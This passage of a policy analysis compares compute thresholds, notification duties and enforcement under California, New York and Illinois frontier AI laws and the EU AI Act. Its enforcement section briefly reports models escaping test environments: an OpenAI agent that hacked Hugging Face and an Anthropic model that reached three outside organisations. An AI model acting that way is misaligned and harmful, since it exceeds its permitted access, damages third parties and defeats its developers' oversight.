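| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| If life is in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Yearly, for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
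| Permission to train | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The information about the Illinois penalties comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Carahsoft also says that only the state's attorney general can enforce the penalties.

For the largest developers, the state laws are closer to the de facto national standard that Davis Wright Tremaine describes than to the emerging patchwork that Levi and colleagues describe. The thresholds match, and a company can comply with all three states' laws by reporting incidents within 72 hours, filing two short statements and paying for one audit. Few could avoid the laws by leaving the three states, which make up roughly 40% of the American AI market by lawmakers' estimate (Dougherty, 2026).

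Because all three laws use the same threshold, none requires a developer to publish a report on a new model trained with 10^26 operations or fewer. By Anthropic's account, most of the Claude models it released in 2026 fell below that threshold. The company could legally have released those models without the reports, even if its larger models made it a frontier developer. This gap limits the compulsory transparency that AEI calls the right starting point, on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

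### Federal challenges

President Trump signed his order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, eight days before New York enacted the RAISE Act. The order targets state laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The federal government is not known to have sued over any of the three frontier laws by early December 2026. But it joined xAI's case against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, which has no compute threshold.

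Section 6 of the White House order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* also requires the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws. The commission would have to base such a standard on statutes written mainly for telephones, broadcasting and other communications. A court would be unlikely to accept that those statutes authorize it without clearer words from Congress.

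Preemption by Congress would be much more effective. The states have already prepared for federal reporting rules. California's emergency office may let developers follow an equally strict federal rule on incidents instead of the state's, and New York's office has a similar power. Illinois would also expect the federal rule to require independent audits. When California's Department of Technology recommends changes to SB 53's definitions, it must align them with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. California might therefore move towards whatever threshold Congress chose for its own reporting duty, such as 10^25 or 10^27, even if Congress left state laws in place.

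## The EU AI Act's systemic-risk threshold

A US developer that sells its models in Europe already has to tell a government about its largest training runs. The EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, of general-purpose models that will take more than 10^25 floating-point operations to train. This threshold is a tenth of the one in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Developers can start training without the Commission's consent, but the Commission can later restrict the model's sale in the EU.

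### The 10^23 and 10^25 thresholds

The Act calls a model "general-purpose" if it can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. It puts duties on the model's "provider", usually the company that developed it.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model is presumptively general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, speech, images or video. The 10^23 figure does not appear in the Act. The test is only an indication, although SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025) calls it a definition. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the example of a model above 10^23 that is not general-purpose because it can only transcribe speech.

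Small companies can easily exceed this threshold, because a run of 10^23 operations costs only about $140,000 in chip rental. The duties are fairly light. Every provider must document how it trained and tested its model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model has "systemic risk".

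According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model has systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities.

Under the EU AI Act, training compute is only evidence of what a model can do, and a provider can try to rebut it. The American state laws have no such procedure. California classifies a general-purpose model as a frontier model only if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how well it performs or how dangerous it is.

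### Notifying the Commission and contesting the presumption

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition "or it becomes known that it will be met", according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page. The two weeks will normally start before training does. According to the Act's recitals, cited by the law firm Pinsent Masons, training takes considerable planning, so providers can tell in advance that they will pass the threshold.

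The Act does not specify how firm a plan must be before a company "knows". A proposal the board might reject is probably not firm enough, but a fixed design and a signed chip contract probably are.

The two-week period can also end after the run begins. If a company settled its plan on 25 February and started training on 1 March, its notice would be due on 11 March. By then, a run using 100,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation would have performed about 3.4 × 10^25 operations, more than three times the threshold.

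A provider can argue when it submits its notification that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The argument must rest on the model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). For example, the developer of a video generator trained with 2 × 10^25 operations could show that the model cannot write software or explain how to make a pathogen. If a language model was trained inefficiently, its developer could show that it scores well below the leading models. A developer that relied on filters to block dangerous requests would have a weaker case, because filters hide a capability without removing it.

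The provider has the burden of proof, and the Commission must reject arguments without enough support. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer. It also does not suspend the provider's duties, so a provider can keep training while it waits but must comply as if the Commission had rejected its arguments.

### Models below the threshold

The Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it took fewer than 10^25 operations. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria:

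- the number of parameters;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the training compute, or estimates of the run's cost, length or energy use;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its results on benchmarks, its autonomy and the tools it can use;
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 businesses in the EU have registered to use it;
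- the number of registered end users.

These criteria could cover a model like DeepSeek's R1, which came close to the best American models even though its base model was trained with about a third of the threshold compute. They also include popularity, so the Commission could consider that thousands of businesses depend on a model, even if its abilities are unremarkable. The Commission is not known to have designated any model under these criteria.

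A provider can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation if it has new and detailed reasons, but must wait at least six months after the designation.

The Commission can also change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, which amends details of an EU law without a full legislative procedure. The change takes effect if neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects within three months. They can extend that period by another three months.

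The Commission's power to change the threshold is more flexible than its American counterparts. California's legislature has to pass a new law to change its threshold, and the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department raise the federal one but not lower it. The Commission can move the EU threshold in either direction to "reflect the state of the art". Article 51 lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Algorithmic improvements favour a lower threshold, but more efficient hardware favours a higher one if officials want to supervise only the leaders. The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

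### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four further duties. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

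Article 55 requires "adequate" cybersecurity, for example, without defining it. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing is voluntary. Most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, although Meta refused in 2025. A company that does not follow the code must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

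A signatory writes a safety and security framework that sets out how it will assess risks and which risks it will accept. It must finalise the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. By the time of release, it must also give the Commission's AI Office a report explaining why it considers the model's risks acceptable. In some cases the full report can arrive up to 15 working days later. The signatory does not have to wait for the AI Office to agree with either document.

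The code also covers how a company organises its safety work. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that providers must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, monitoring them and checking that the whole system works. The people responsible must get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company that reserved all its chips for training, leaving its safety team unable to test the model, would break the code.

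Signatories must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days of learning of the model's involvement.

Signatories commit to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This is the most important commitment for training and the closest the EU system comes to a condition on it. If a test during a run showed an unacceptable risk, the company would have to add safeguards or stop. However, the company writes and applies the criteria itself, and the AI Office's main role is to question whether it has done so properly.

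### What the Commission can do

If the AI Office doubts that a provider is complying, it normally starts with a "technical compliance dialogue". If that isn't enough, the Commission can demand information. If the answers are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself. It can then require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model.

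The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials evaluating a model demand its weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. They can also make the provider switch off its logs so that it cannot see how they are testing the model. These powers are much stronger than those in the US government's voluntary review.

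The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A company with €50 billion in turnover could pay up to €1.5 billion. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply.

In urgent cases, the implementing regulation allows the Commission to take interim measures before opening formal proceedings. These include "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission must first identify a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and make an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act.

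A provider could challenge this power. The Commission adopted the regulation under two articles of the Act that let it set detailed arrangements for evaluations and for proceedings that may lead to fines. The provider could argue that an order keeping a model off the market goes well beyond procedure. The Commission could reply that the Act already lets it request such a restriction and that the regulation only sets out how it would do so in an emergency.

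### What applies now

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrective measures or impose fines until 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they put on the market before August 2025. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is one such model.

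The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system, but left Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. It also removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice by a formal legal act. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate, and such codes have "limited legal effect", according to the regulation's recitals.

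Under the omnibus, the AI Office now supervises most systems, such as chatbots, that a company builds on its own model, and can inspect the company's premises in the EU. It could search an American developer's Dublin office, for instance, but not a data centre in Texas.

### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions about Article 55. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese analysis, puts the number of recipients at more than 30, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

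On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases officials could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not publicly threatened a recall over specific incidents before.

Those incidents involved models that broke out of tests. According to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office asked about an OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model that gained access to three outside organisations. It had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wanted to know in November how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. The Commission is not known to have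 fined a provider or restricted a model by early December.

The AI Office has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a think tank, for at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, Pour Demain and other groups also complained that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute. A developer that reported 9 × 10^24 operations after using 2 × 10^25 might escape notice if its model did not stand out in tests.

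### Models that are still in testing

The incidents also raised a legal question that matters for any control on training: whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act regulates models placed on the EU market and excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping" before they reach it. Huxiu concludes that this exclusion leaves a structural gap, because the model that attacked Hugging Face was in internal testing and OpenAI did not plan to release it.

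But the exclusion cannot cover everything that happens before release. Otherwise, it would make little sense to require a company to notify the Commission when it learns that a model will pass the threshold, and the mention of risks from development in Article 55 would serve no purpose. A sensible reading of the provisions together is that duties begin during training if the company intends to sell the model in the EU, while a model meant only for internal research stays outside the Act.

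That reading gives a company some control over when its duties begin. It could describe a run as research and decide whether to release the model only after training had finished. The Commission could cite budgets and sales plans as evidence that the company always intended to sell the model, but it would first have to obtain them. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. California's law is clearer here because it requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks from internal use.

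### A run of 3 × 10^26 operations

The March run would be far above the EU threshold. Suppose the company planning it has $2 billion in annual revenue, has signed the Code of Practice and settles its plan on 20 January 2027. It intends to release the model in the EU and the United States on 1 July.

1. By 3 February, it notifies the Commission, giving its estimate of 3 × 10^26 operations. It could try to contest the presumption, but a general-purpose language model at 30 times the threshold would have little chance.
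2. On 1 March, it starts training without waiting for a reply. The run passes 10^25 operations on 3 March, the last day for finalising its safety framework if it gave notice on 3 February.
3. At the end of May, training finishes. The company evaluates the model, and the AI Office may ask questions or demand access.
4. Before 1 July, it appoints a representative in the EU, as the Act requires of foreign providers, and prepares its report on the model's risks.
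5. On 1 July, it releases the model unless the Commission has intervened.

| | EU Act and code | US federal law | California, for a large developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | Above 10^25, or by designation | None in force | Above 10^26 |
| Notice of the run | Within two weeks of knowing it will pass 10^25 | None | None |
| Permission to train | Not required | Not required | Not required |
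| Safety framework | Sent to the AI Office | Voluntary | Published |
| Theft of weights, nobody hurt | Report within five days | No AI-specific duty | No report under SB 53 |
| Official tests before release | Commission can demand access | Voluntary | None |
| Power to stop release | Yes, in the EU | Export controls, for foreign access | None under SB 53 |
| Maximum fine | About $60 million for this company | None for training | $1 million per violation |

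A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations falls outside all three state laws but is at nine times the EU threshold. If Congress barred federal agencies from requiring pre-approval for runs below 10^26 operations, this run would be exempt from US licensing, but the company's duties in Europe would not change.

A company that kept its model out of Europe would have no duties under these provisions. A US training licence would apply to every large run in the country, whereas the EU's rules apply only to developers that want European customers.

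### Does this amount to pre-approval?

Under the EU system, a provider notifies officials but can train a model without their approval or review. A backlog at the AI Office therefore does not delay training, but it does mean that more models reach the market without a thorough check.

The Act will also require an independent body to certify some high-risk AI systems, including certain biometric ones, before a company can sell them. EU legislators chose not to impose that requirement on general-purpose models, whatever their training compute.

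A critic could reply that the distinction means little to a company that depends on European revenue. The Commission learns about the run early, can question the company during training, and can block the release if it finds an apparent breach and an urgent danger. A company that has spent $432 million on a run would be foolish to ignore an official's concerns in April, even without a formal order.

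The EU system can therefore be described as notification backed by a possible veto over sales. It still differs from a licence, which would require the company to make its case before it could start. Under the EU system, the Commission has to find grounds for acting, and the company can challenge its decision in court.

The Commission's power over the training run is much weaker. Suppose officials learned on 1 April that the company was protecting its weights badly. They could demand information, require the company to meet its cybersecurity duty and threaten a fine. But the Act's list of measures covers restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and does not mention halting its training. Officials might argue that a pause was an "appropriate measure" to secure the weights, while the company would answer that the model was still in development and not yet on the EU market. The FRONTIER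 Act's emergency orders, by contrast, would expressly cover development.
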